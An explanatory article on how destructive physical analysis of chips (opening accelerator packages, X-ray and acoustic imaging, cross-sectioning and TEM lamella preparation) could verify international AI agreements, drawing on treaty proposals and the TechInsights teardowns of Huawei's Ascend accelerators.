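# Destructive Physical Analysis of Chips for Verifying AI Agreements

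## What inspectors would want to learn from a chip, and how chips are built

Destructive physical analysis means taking apart a finished electronic part to learn what its maker built and how. To analyze a computer chip, a laboratory opens the housing, removes or cuts through the layers of circuitry, and photographs them with electron microscopes. This process destroys the chip. Military and aerospace buyers have checked the quality of parts this way for decades, and commercial firms use closely related methods to study competitors' products. More recently, researchers who design possible international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have considered using it for verification, which means checking that the parties comply.

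Under an AI agreement, a factory would declare which chips it makes and how many. Inspectors would have some of those chips, taken from the production line, a warehouse or a data centre, and would want to know whether the declaration is true. The outside of a chip is weak evidence because the maker can print any name on the lid. Querying the chip electronically adds little, because the maker also wrote the software that generates the reply. The transistors and wiring are much harder to falsify, because a chip cannot do arithmetic without the circuits for it. No AI treaty with such inspections exists, so estimates of what they could achieve rely on commercial teardowns, hardware security research and published proposals.

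### How a chip is built

Designers first use a specialised programming language to describe what the chip should do. Software translates this description into a netlist, which lists the circuit's gates and the connections between them, and builds the gates from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that are reused across the chip. Other software then places every cell and routes every wire. The result is the layout file, usually in the GDSII format, which represents each layer of the chip as a large collection of polygons. The foundry, the company that manufactures the chip, often adjusts these polygons to suit its own process, so the finished chip may differ slightly from the designer's file even when nobody has cheated.

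A mask maker turns the adjusted file into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer or part of a layer. A lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto the light-sensitive coating of a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 millimetres across. After developing the coating, the foundry etches the uncovered areas, deposits material on them or implants atoms in them. It then repeats the process with the next mask. The whole sequence takes months, and the foundry can reuse the same set of masks for many more wafers.

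The foundry builds the transistors first. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one electrode, the gate, controls the current through a channel of silicon. In a FinFET the channel is an upright fin with the gate wrapped over it, while in the newer gate-all-around transistor the gate surrounds a channel made of several stacked sheets. The foundry then builds layers of wiring, called the metal stack, above the transistors. Engineers number these layers M0, M1 and so on from the bottom up, and vertical connections called vias join one layer to the next. The lowest wires are the finest and link neighbouring transistors, while the upper ones are thicker and carry power and long-distance signals.

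Even an old chip contains many layers of different materials and thicknesses. Torrance and James's *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* describes a Texas Instruments phone processor of the "65 nm" generation with seven metal layers, the thinnest 0.15 micrometres thick and the thickest 1.4. Six kinds of insulating material separated them, and the insulator under the transistor gates was 2.2 nanometres thick. A label such as "65 nm" or "7 nm" names a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology, and does not give the measured size of anything on the chip. Inspectors can, however, measure the spacing of the fins, gates and wires, which differs between nodes and between foundries.

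When the last layer is complete, the foundry tests the wafer and a saw cuts it into dies, each a single piece of silicon that carries a circuit. The dies of AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, are among the largest in production. At 800 square millimetres each, only sixty or so fit on a wafer. Most of an accelerator's arithmetic takes place in blocks that multiply matrices, and designers copy these blocks many times across the die.

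The die then goes into a package, the housing that protects it and connects it to a circuit board. An accelerator's package usually also holds stacks of memory dies, known as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the processor. An interposer, a thin layer of silicon or organic material, connects the processor to the memory. A single accelerator may therefore contain dozens of pieces of silicon from two or three manufacturers.

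### How electron microscopes see it

Ordinary light microscopes stopped being sufficient for this work a long time ago. Torrance and James, both engineers at the Canadian firm Chipworks, found optical images adequate down to the 0.25-micrometre generation and inadequate from 0.18 micrometres on. Laboratories now depend on three instruments:

- A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a beam of electrons over a surface and builds up an image point by point. It can photograph large areas, but only what lies at or near the surface.
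- A transmission electron microscope (TEM) sends electrons through a very thin slice of material and shows structures smaller than a nanometre, such as the layers around a transistor's gate.
- A focused ion beam (FIB) cuts or removes material at a chosen spot. Among other things, it carves out the lamella, the slice some tens of nanometres thick that goes into a TEM.

An SEM images only the surface, so a laboratory that wants the wiring of a whole chip has to remove the layers one at a time and photograph each one, a process called delayering. Full-chip extraction delayers the entire die and recovers the complete netlist from the images. Targeted analysis covers only the layers or regions relevant to one question and takes far less work.

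### Where the practice comes from

The name comes from MIL-STD-1580, a US Department of Defense standard titled *Destructive Physical Analysis for Electronic, Electromagnetic, and Electromechanical Parts*. The standard has set the framework for such work since 1980, according to *Destructive Physical Analysis (DPA) of Electronic Components* (Lilani, Devaney and colleagues, 2025), a primer hosted by NASA. Technicians destroy a few parts from each production lot to judge the rest. They begin with nondestructive tests, such as X-rays and acoustic microscopy. Then they dissolve or cut away the package, inspect the die, pull on the bond wires until they break and examine cross-sections. They are looking mainly for poor workmanship, but Lilani and colleagues also list investigating counterfeits and detecting changes in design, materials or processes among the purposes.

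The standard sets the sample at 2 per cent of a lot or five parts, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of thirty. That means destroying five parts from a lot of 200 and twenty from a lot of 1,000. In practice, Lilani and colleagues note, the most common sample is one to five parts, depending on what the part costs. A sample of five from a large lot has at least a 90 per cent chance of catching a fault only if more than a third of the lot has it. That is tolerable for manufacturing errors such as a bad batch of solder, which tend to affect many parts at once, but a manufacturer who wants to hide something can alter fewer parts.

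Military inspection also stops well short of working out what a circuit does. The methods for that come from commercial reverse engineering. Torrance and James divide its customers into manufacturers who want technical information about rival products and patent lawyers who want evidence of infringement. American law expressly permits the work for teaching, analysis and evaluation, and Japan and the European Union have similar legislation. The simplest service is a teardown, which identifies the components in a product. Process analysis goes further and establishes how a chip was made and from what, and circuit extraction goes further still. When Torrance and James wrote their survey, the firm Chipworks was extracting circuits from 45 nm chips with up to twelve metal layers. A treaty inspectorate would borrow its sampling from the military standard and most of its technique from firms like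 Chipworks.

### What treaty proposals say about chip production

Most proposals would monitor chip production by watching factories and counting output, much as nuclear inspectors monitor the production of fissile material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and confine every cluster more powerful than sixteen NVIDIA H100 accelerators to declared facilities. Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor production from fabrication onwards, including memory, processors, testing, packaging and assembly, and follow each new chip until it is installed. Production would stop where monitoring was not feasible.

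The draft leaves monitoring methods to a future annex, and Article VI and its notes do not mention destroying samples. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem that destructive analysis addresses. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a factory and X-ray some of them. Scher and colleagues write in the notes that chips are more complicated because their function is hard to tell from the outside. They also write that AI chips are easy to distinguish from smartphone chips by their large HBM capacity and their matrix-multiplication circuits. These claims can both be true only if the inspector looks inside the package and, for the multiplication circuits, at the die itself.

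*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) goes into more detail on how a state might cheat. A declared factory could under-report its output or run undeclared machines, or the state could build a secret factory. To counter under-reporting, the paper suggests putting instruments on the production machines, checking purchases of materials and continuously monitoring everything that leaves the site. Inspectors would also pick chips at random by serial number and check them for tampering, though the paper doesn't specify how. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly proposes that inspectors check a sample of chips for required features, possibly midway through production. Inspecting at that stage has an advantage because the lower layers of a half-finished wafer are still uncovered.

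The required sample size depends on how common the offending chips are. If *K* of *N* chips are offending, a random sample of about 2.3 × *N*/*K* chips has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes, very conservatively, that there are 2.5 billion chips in all and that a serious violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them, which implies 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year. No inspectorate would destroy accelerators on that scale. However, if 100,000 of ten million chips were offending, the required sample would be only 230. Destructive sampling is therefore a plausible way to detect violations that affect a substantial share of production, but it is poorly suited to finding rare exceptions.

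*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists destructive analysis of a random sample of chips among the ways to establish that hardware matches its disclosed design. Inspectors would delayer and scan the sampled chips, compare the manufactured layout with the claimed layout, and then confirm that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed netlist. To save time, they could delayer many copies of a chip in parallel, each down to a different layer, or scan only a critical component such as a security module. The paper describes the whole procedure as technically ambitious.

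Baker and colleagues want to use destructive analysis to find hardware Trojans (malicious circuits hidden in a chip) and false performance specifications, which would distort any calculation of how much computing a data centre has done. This purpose is narrower than monitoring production, and they do not suggest using the method to discover undeclared chips or factories.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, is more doubtful about examining finished chips at all. There is no known non-destructive way to image an advanced chip, which has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and a state cannot destroy the chips it wants to use. The report describes layer-by-layer imaging but calls its feasibility "unclear". That seems too pessimistic about the principle, since Chipworks was already selling the service in the 45 nm era, though it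 is less certain that laboratories can do the same for a whole accelerator on a current node. The report's second objection is harder to answer, because there is no known way to prove two chips identical, so dozens of clean samples do not guarantee that the next chip is clean. The report accepts that random inspection can still work where a cheat would have to modify many chips, but not where one altered chip is enough.

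*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers the more serious threat from states to be widespread tampering, in which a backdoor is introduced during design, packaging or at the foundry and affects an entire production run. Examining a small sample of chips has a good chance of catching such a backdoor. The paper lists cross-section analysis as one way to detect this tampering, along with inspection and inconsistencies in chip registries. It also argues that protection against states need not be perfect as long as an attack leaves evidence.

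*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a later Oxford paper, considers threats from design through to manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips, and verification by neutral third parties. Destructive analysis could be one of those layers if the designs' owners could keep their secrets.

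### Six questions about a sampled chip

These proposals require inspectors to learn different things about a chip, with very different amounts of work. A single cross-section may identify the manufacturing process, while a search for a hidden circuit may involve the entire die. An inspectorate might ask a laboratory six basic questions.

1. Is this the declared product? The simplest fraud is substitution, in which a familiar lid covers a different die. Inspectors can test for it by comparing the sample with a reference chip they already trust.
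2. Which process and foundry made it? Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips come from versions of one "5 nm" process at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, which probably only two or three plants can run. A die with unfamiliar dimensions or materials could point to a factory that nobody declared.
3. Is it an AI accelerator, and how much arithmetic hardware has it? The draft treaty counts computing power in H100-equivalents, and sixteen of them would need about two years to reach its training limit. If each chip had twice the declared capacity, one year would do.
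4. What memory and links does it have? HBM helps to set accelerators apart from other processors, and fast links allow thousands of chips to work on one model.
5. Does the circuit differ from the declared one? The difference could be an added Trojan, a missing security feature that the treaty requires, or a disabled block that the owner could later switch on.
6. Does it come from an undeclared production run? This concerns the chip's history more than its design. A foundry that secretly runs extra wafers with the declared masks will produce dies with the same circuit, the same dimensions and the same materials as the declared ones.

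## Opening the package of an AI accelerator

A laboratory can answer some of these questions, at least partly, before it photographs any transistors. Once the package is open, an analyst can count the dies, measure them, read their markings and often identify the maker of the memory. Opening the package is harder than it used to be, because laboratories developed their standard methods for chips with one die encased in plastic. Several of those methods would ruin an AI accelerator's package and the evidence inside it.

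### From the lid to the circuit board

A metal lid usually covers the package, protecting the silicon and carrying heat to the cooler. Some makers leave the dies bare and put a stiff metal frame around them instead. Under the lid, a thermal interface material (a paste, pad or soft metal) fills the small gaps between the lid and the silicon. The dies sit side by side below this material, with hard resin between them.

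The processor dies lie face down, with their transistors and wiring on the underside, so removing the lid exposes only the blank back of the silicon. Micro-bumps, tiny copper pillars tipped with solder, connect each die to the interposer beneath it. An epoxy called underfill surrounds the bumps and holds the joint together. According to Lin and Landin's *Innovative failure analysis solutions for advanced packaging*, a white paper from the American instrument maker Thermo Fisher Scientific, larger solder bumps join the interposer to the package substrate, a miniature circuit board, and still larger solder balls join the substrate to the main board.

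An HBM stack has a similar structure, but vertical. Memory dies sit on a base die that communicates with the processor, and copper columns called through-silicon vias run through the dies to connect them. Nvidia's B200 accelerator has eight such stacks, according to the teardown firm TechInsights (2025). SK hynix supplied them, and each has eight memory dies and a base die. With the two processor dies, the package contains 74 pieces of silicon, not counting the small bridges that connect them.

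### Interposers and hybrid bonding

TSMC packages most leading accelerators with a technology called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It comes in three variants with different interposers:

- CoWoS-S has a single large silicon interposer. Nvidia used it for the A100 and H100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*.
- CoWoS-R has an organic interposer, made of polymer layers with copper wiring.
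- CoWoS-L has an organic interposer with small silicon bridges embedded where neighbouring dies need dense connections. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* identifies it in the B200, the first Nvidia product to use bridges.

A silicon interposer expands with heat at the same rate as the dies, which makes heating less risky, but it is thin and brittle and can crack from end to end if a laboratory bends the package while prying off the lid. An organic interposer bends more easily, but strong acids attack it, and it expands more than silicon when heated. CoWoS-L combines hard and soft materials in one layer, so a beam or grinding tool removes some parts faster than others. Its bridges, which carry the fast connections between dies, lie under the edges of the dies, where an analyst might otherwise choose to cut. A laboratory studying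 those connections has to locate the bridges first.

Hybrid bonding is a bigger obstacle because it joins the copper pads of two dies directly, with no solder and no gap for underfill. With ordinary micro-bumps, a laboratory can melt the solder and dissolve or soften the underfill. Neither method works on a hybrid bond, so the analyst has to grind away one die to reach the other or cut through both. AMD already stacks processor dies this way in its MI300 accelerators, and the microscope maker ZEISS notes that hybrid bonding is spreading from camera sensors into memory.

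Huawei plans to present an HBM design with five hybrid-bonded layers at a conference in February 2027 (Faisal, *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, 2026). It is unclear how close the design is to production (TechNode, *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix*, 2026). If Huawei manufactures it, inspectors will not be able to take the stacks apart with heat.

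### Inspection before cutting

The laboratory first photographs and measures the package and records its part number, serial number and date code, which the analyst will later compare with the markings inside. The laboratory also runs any electrical tests at this stage, because a large dose of X-rays can alter transistors and the later steps will destroy them.

The next step is X-ray computed tomography, which rotates the package in front of an X-ray source and combines hundreds of images into a three-dimensional model. Lin and Landin put the resolution at about 1 micrometre for ordinary instruments and about 50 nanometres for the finest. That is enough to locate every die outline, bump and through-silicon via, and an analyst can count the dies in a memory stack from the rows of bumps between them. Lin and Landin consider the technique unsuitable for the dense wiring inside a modern processor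 die.

Large packages are difficult to scan because the sample has to rotate without hitting the X-ray source. A larger sample must sit farther from the source, and in an ordinary instrument the image becomes coarser with distance. ZEISS sells microscopes that compensate with lenses behind the sample. Its engineers used one to scan an AI package 55 millimetres square, with the lid removed but the rest intact, and resolved micro-bumps 25 micrometres across.

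Acoustic microscopy detects flaws that X-rays tend to miss. A transducer sends ultrasound into the package, usually through water, and records the echoes from each boundary between materials. An air gap reflects almost all the sound, so places where layers have separated show up clearly. These places matter to an inspector mainly because the die is likely to crack there during opening. Unusual gaps in the underfill might also mean that somebody has replaced a component.

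Higher frequencies show finer detail but penetrate less deeply. Lin and Landin put the resolution at about 50 micrometres at 10 to 50 megahertz and about 1 micrometre or better above 500 megahertz, where the sound no longer reaches deep layers. Stacks of many thin dies are particularly hard to examine because each surface adds its own echo. ZEISS reports that the method has become less useful for such packages and that laboratories now rely more on X-rays.

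### Removing the lid and freeing the dies

If adhesive holds the lid, a technician can cut through it with a thin blade and lift the lid off. If the thermal material is indium, a soft metal that melts at 157 °C, the technician also has to heat the package gently. The technician can instead mill the lid away. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, mentions milling as the way to remove a metal lid that covers several dies. Prying can crack the silicon, and a milling tool can cut into it.

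The tool is likely to cut too deep in some places because large dies are not flat. The package and silicon shrink by different amounts as they cool after assembly, which leaves the die bowed. *Sample Preparation and Delayering*, a University of Florida lecture by Asadi, describes a 672-square-millimetre die with a bow of about 180 micrometres. A machine ground the die from a thickness of 775 micrometres to 24, and the bow relaxed to about 125 micrometres as it did so. A tool moving in a flat plane would have cut through the circuit in some places before reaching it in others. The machine avoided this by repeatedly measuring the remaining silicon and adjusting its path, and it kept the final thickness between 22.5 and 26.9 micrometres.

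Acid is the usual way to open a plastic package. Asadi lists sulfuric acid, nitric acid and mixtures of the two, used at carefully controlled temperatures. In a traditional package the die lies face up under the plastic, so dissolving the plastic uncovers the circuit and leaves the silicon largely unharmed. The main worry is damage to the thin wires around the edge of the die.

An accelerator's circuit faces down, so acid applied from above reaches only the back of the die. Acid that seeps in at the sides dissolves the resin and underfill that hold the assembly together, and nitric acid also attacks the copper and solder in the micro-bumps. In CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L packages it can destroy the interposer too. The laboratory may be left with a usable processor die but little evidence of how the maker connected it to the memory. Acid is more suitable for cleaning a die that has already come loose.

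Heat can free a die by melting the solder underneath. Common lead-free solders melt at around 220 °C, but the epoxy underfill only softens, so the technician has to pull or twist the die loose. The parts also expand at different rates, which can cause warping, cracking and separation of layers, according to Lin and Landin. Plasma is a gentler method in which a reactive gas removes the polymer and leaves most metal and silicon in place, but it works slowly and is better for removing residues than for opening whole packages.

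To study the processor's wiring, the laboratory can turn the package over and grind from below. Grinding removes the substrate, then the interposer and the bumps, and exposes the top of the metal stack. This destroys the interposer, so the laboratory usually needs more than one sample. Karadağ and colleagues report that analysts often sacrifice one sample, cutting across all its layers to learn their materials and thicknesses, before they choose a method for the others.

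### How fast lasers and ion beams cut

Lasers and focused ion beams both leave the rest of the package undisturbed, but they cut at very different speeds. Most published figures come from companies that sell the instruments, including ZEISS and Thermo Fisher Scientific (*Removing Large Volumes of Material Fast with FIB-SEMs*). The table gives the time needed to remove one cubic millimetre, with Thermo Fisher's approximate hourly rates converted to match.

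| Tool | ZEISS, for silicon | Thermo Fisher Scientific |
|---|---|---|
| Femtosecond laser | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Plasma FIB (xenon in the ZEISS figure) | 17 days | 42 days |
| Gallium FIB | 116 days | no figure |

The two companies' figures differ by a factor of two to five, partly because ZEISS chose a laser setting that leaves a smooth surface, but they agree that a laser is hundreds or thousands of times faster than a plasma FIB. Grinding is still the practical way to remove a whole die, because even a laser is too slow. An 800-square-millimetre die of normal thickness contains roughly 600 cubic millimetres of silicon, which would take nearly two weeks to remove at ZEISS's laser rate and 28 years with its plasma FIB.

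The tools work best in combination. ZEISS reports that its engineers used X-rays to locate a defect 5 micrometres wide in a micro-bump almost a millimetre below the surface of a test package. They then removed the material in front of it with a laser in 29 minutes and polished the cut with a gallium beam in another 22. ZEISS says a good mechanical cross-section through a row of much larger bumps can take more than two days.

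Each beam can also damage the sample. Thermo Fisher warns that lasers with nanosecond pulses heat the surrounding material and cause microcracks. A femtosecond laser, whose pulses are about a million times shorter, largely avoids this. Ion beams leave streaks on the cut surface where hard and soft materials lie next to each other, as they often do in these packages. Analysts can reduce the streaks by rocking the sample or changing the type of ion.

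### Taking out a memory stack

A laboratory can remove an HBM stack whole or cut through it in place. Removal allows the analyst to examine the underside and treat the stack as a separate sample. Evidence of how well removal works comes from smuggling. US rules prohibit the export of HBM to China on its own, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor, so smugglers have mounted memory beside nearly useless processors. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by the technology news site *The Information*, which found that Chinese workshops heat these packages until the solder softens and then lift off the memory. Many of the stacks crack or warp during the journey and handling.

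Those packages may have been easier to take apart than a normal accelerator. The research firm SemiAnalysis suspected that packagers in an earlier version of the scheme had used weak, low-temperature solder to make disassembly easier, according to ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*. But the workshops need memory that still works, while a laboratory can tolerate a few cracks. It can count and measure the dies in a broken stack, though it needs an intact, flat die to remove the layers one by one.

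Cutting the stack in place avoids the heat and preserves the stack's connection to the interposer. The analyst saws or laser-cuts down through the stack, polishes the exposed face and photographs it with an SEM. The image shows every memory die, the base die and the bonds between them, but only in one plane. The analyst needs another sample or a second stack from the same package to see a die's surface.

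TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a full examination of a Micron memory stack extracted from an Nvidia B300 accelerator. The firm used X-rays, cross-sections, an SEM and delayering. It found twelve 24-gigabit memory dies on a base die, for a total of 36 gigabytes, and identified the Micron process that produced them. It also recorded the spacing of the connections, the density of the through-silicon vias, the bonding materials, the underfill chemistry and how Micron cut the dies from the wafer. An inspectorate could use such details as reference data for stacks whose markings are missing or false.

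Identifying who made a memory stack may become harder. The company that makes the memory dies has normally supplied the base die as well, so a marking on either would identify it. Counterpoint Research's *The Trillion Dollar Bottleneck* describes an Nvidia plan to design the base die itself and have memory companies build it to order. Inspectors would then have to examine the memory dies above the base die to be sure who made the stack.

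### What the open package shows

Die size alone can expose a crude substitution. According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. That difference is large enough to detect with a ruler. If the process node is known, the total die area also gives a rough upper limit on how much arithmetic hardware the chip can hold, but not the actual amount.

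Dies usually have their own identifiers, which often differ from the name on the package. The B200's package is marked GB100-886N-A1, while the die inside is the GB102-A01, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis*. The foundry forms such markings in the metal layers with the same masks as the wiring. Forging one therefore requires a new mask, which is much harder than reprinting a lid. Since the die lies face down, the analyst has to either detach it or look through the silicon with an infrared microscope to read the marking.

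The date code gives the year and week the package was assembled, so "2512" would usually mean the twelfth week of 2025. The dies may be older, since they may have spent years in storage before assembly. The memory offers a limited check on age, because a memory stack cannot be older than the process used to make it.

Two samples can differ without any cheating. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report many variants of the Ascend 950 with different core counts, cache sizes and HBM stack heights, although they suspect that some exist only for testing or in simulation. Huawei also sorts its processor dies and memory stacks by quality and pairs weaker dies with weaker stacks. A treaty declaration would need to list each variant and its permitted components so that an inspector who found a shorter stack than expected could tell whether it was a violation.

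### The teardowns of Huawei's Ascend accelerators

Commercial laboratories have already used these methods in a case that resembles a treaty dispute. Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. Huawei said it complied with the rules and relied on the Chinese foundry SMIC for its recent processors. Governments therefore had a strong interest in who made its Ascend accelerators.

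TSMC legally manufactured the original Ascend 910, which launched in 2019. Its package contained a processor die, an input/output die, four HBM stacks and two dummy dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. Dummy dies are pieces of silicon without working circuits that give the package support and an even surface. Counting all eight shapes visible from above as working parts would therefore have overestimated the hardware. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei redesigned the processor die for SMIC, and photographs of the 910 and the later 910B show clearly different layouts.

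In October 2024, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's best accelerators and found a 910B die from TSMC. The evidence was thin at that point, because the report relied on anonymous sources and TechInsights declined to comment. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei denied having produced chips through TSMC after the 2020 rules took effect and said it had "never launched the 910B chip".

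The next teardown gave stronger evidence for the finding. On 25 August 2025, TechInsights (2025) confirmed that it had received an Ascend 910C, which combines two 910B dies, and had completed its first analyses. On 3 October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the results and attributed them to TechInsights. The firm had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the processor dies. It also found HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, from Samsung and SK hynix. The Samsung and SK hynix parts came from different samples, according to Bloomberg's full story.

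TechInsights released the detailed analyses only to subscribers, so outsiders cannot check every step, but TSMC's reply supports the main conclusion. TSMC did not deny making the dies and said they appeared to be the same ones TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024. It added that it had since stopped making and shipping that chip. According to Bloomberg, a company called Sophgo had ordered the dies from TSMC without disclosing that it would pass them to Huawei. SemiAnalysis estimated the resulting stockpile at 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs.

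The teardowns identified the manufacturers, but the account of how the parts reached Huawei came from company records and investigative reporting. The teardowns also could not confirm TSMC's statement that the dies were old, because newer dies from the same masks would probably have looked identical. SK hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei in 2020, and the reported findings also do not show when or through whom Huawei obtained the memory stacks.

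A small sample could also have misrepresented the product line. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that Huawei would ship 653,000 910Cs in 2025, using dies from both TSMC and SMIC. A laboratory that opened one or two packages might find dies from only one foundry. If a tenth of the packages contained SMIC dies, inspectors would have to open 22 at random for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

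It is also unclear whether more recent Ascend accelerators use foreign memory. Huawei says that the Ascend 950 uses its own HBM, but Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, notes that the company has not named the source. Stan reports, again citing *The Information*, that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK hynix memory. A laboratory could test both claims by opening several samples and comparing the memory dies with known products. It might also find signs of smuggling. Each round of heating thickens the layer of mixed metal that forms where solder meets copper, so a stack removed from one package and soldered into another could have unusual joints. Inspectors would need undisturbed stacks of the same model for comparison.

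## Cutting a cross-section to identify the manufacturing process

The argument over Huawei's Ascend accelerators was about which foundry had made the processor dies. Photographs from above are weak evidence of this because the arrangement of blocks on a die is mostly the designer's choice. Tom's Hardware described the 910B as a SMIC product in an article comparing die photographs, but TechInsights later found 910B dies from TSMC. The dimensions of the fins, gates and wires depend much more on the foundry's process than the arrangement of blocks does. A laboratory can measure many of these dimensions at once by cutting the die vertically and photographing the cut face.

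Laboratories usually cut the cross-section first, on a separate die, because the result guides how they remove layers from the next one. The first die is rarely usable for anything else afterwards. University of Waterloo's *FIB lamella preparation process* describes working from pieces about a centimetre square. An accelerator die is nearly three centimetres across, so a laboratory following that practice would have to break it up.

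An SEM image of the polished face is good enough to measure the upper wires, which can be more than a micrometre apart. The fins and the lowest wires are only tens of nanometres apart, so measuring them accurately requires cutting a lamella and imaging it in a TEM.

### Making a lamella

A finished lamella is only a few micrometres wide. *Development of Ultra-thin TEM Lamella Preparation Technique* (Zhang, Popielarski and colleagues, 2020), written by engineers at the foundry GlobalFoundries, describes five steps for making one.

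1. The analyst chooses and finds the site. This can be difficult because the electron beam shrinks the soft insulation between the wires of a modern chip. Demarest, Tierney and colleagues, in *Sample Preparation Challenges in Advanced Semiconductor Test Structures*, describe finding the approximate place with an optical microscope, digging down to a recognisable feature with the ion beam and moving a known distance from there.
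2. The FIB deposits a protective strip of metal, typically platinum, over the site. GlobalSino, an online guide to microscopy, gives its usual size as 1 to 2 micrometres wide, 5 to 30 long and 2 to 3 high. If the surface is delicate, the electron beam lays down the first 0.1 micrometres because the ion beam would damage it, as CUNY ASRC's *TEM Lamella Sample Preparation* recommends.
3. The ion beam digs a trench on each side of the strip and leaves a thin wall standing between them.
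4. The technician attaches a fine needle to the wall with a dab of platinum, cuts the wall free, lifts it out and fixes it to a small metal grid that fits into the TEM.
5. A weaker ion beam, almost parallel to the wall, shaves both faces down to the final thickness.

The last step limits the quality of the image because the ion beam scrambles the crystal near each surface. Zhang and colleagues put the damage at about 8 nanometres on each side of an ordinary 50-nanometre slice, which leaves 34 nanometres of intact silicon. Thinning the slice upside down with a 2-kilovolt beam produces a 20-nanometre slice with 1 to 2 nanometres of damage per side. Their method finishes at 500 volts and produces slices 10 to 15 nanometres thick. Demarest and colleagues report that by 2019 a laboratory could repeatedly make slices of 20 nanometres or less in about half an hour each.

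The microscope's beam often scans the slice point by point while a detector collects the electrons that atoms have deflected through large angles. In a very thin slice, each point's brightness is roughly proportional to the square of the atomic number (Karapetyan, Zeltmann and colleagues, 2025, *3D Atomic-Scale Metrology of Strain Relaxation and Roughness*). A hafnium atom in the insulation around a gate therefore appears about 26 times as bright as a silicon atom in the channel.

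Laboratories use energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS) to identify materials, because brightness alone doesn't identify them reliably. The electron beam makes the atoms in the slice emit X-rays, and each element emits them at characteristic energies. A second detector records these energies at every point and produces a map of each element. The maps help distinguish, for example, a copper wire from the thin lining that keeps its copper from spreading into the insulation.

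### Cutting along and across the gates

In a FinFET circuit, the fins run in one direction and the gates cross them at right angles. The lower wiring layers alternate between these two directions, with M0 and M2 parallel to the fins and M1 and M3 parallel to the gates. Wires are easiest to measure when the cut exposes their ends, so a laboratory needs at least two lamellae, cut at right angles to each other.

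The first cut, called a fin-cut, runs along a gate and slices through the fins. The fins appear as a row of upright teeth with the gate material draped over them. The analyst can measure the fins' height, width and pitch, which is the distance from a point on one feature to the same point on the next. This cut also shows the pitches of M0 and M2 and the height of the standard cells. Cell height is a distance across the surface of the die. The cells sit in rows of equal height, and wide power wires mark the edges of each row.

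The second, a gate-cut, runs along a fin and slices through the gates. It shows the gate pitch, the M1 and M3 pitches, and where the electrical contacts land on the transistors. In either cut, a slice that is 10 degrees off makes the pitch look only about 1.5 per cent larger than it is.

### Gate-all-around transistors and power wiring on the back

The thickness of the lamella is a more serious source of error. A TEM image flattens everything in the slice into one picture, so if a feature is thinner than the slice, its neighbours appear on top of it. Microscopists call this the projection effect. *Beware of Artifacts When Characterizing Nanometer Device Features*, by Zhao, Porter and colleagues, describes a memory circuit in which extra layers seemed to lie under the gates. EDS maps showed hafnium and tantalum there, which belonged to the gates. The layers appeared because the bottom of a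 gate was uneven and the image of the thick slice superimposed its high and low parts.

Zhang and colleagues had the same problem while investigating a leaking transistor. Their first slice seemed to show crystal defects at the tips of the fins, along with arsenic and phosphorus that should not have been there. They thinned the slice twice more, taking new images each time. The defects disappeared and the arsenic and phosphorus signals fell sharply, so both had come from neighbouring parts of the transistor. An inspector who stopped after the first image might have mistaken the effects of a thick sample for signs of an unusual manufacturing process.

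Gate-all-around transistors leave even less room for error. Demarest and colleagues examined stacked-sheet transistors with gates 12 nanometres long and 44 to 48 nanometres apart. A slice 100 nanometres thick, cut along a gate, would include at least two gates and the material between them. Even a 20-nanometre slice is thicker than the gate is long. Before FIB instruments improved, the team had to thin these samples further with a beam of argon ions. This took four times as long as preparing an ordinary lamella, and they did it only when they had no alternative.

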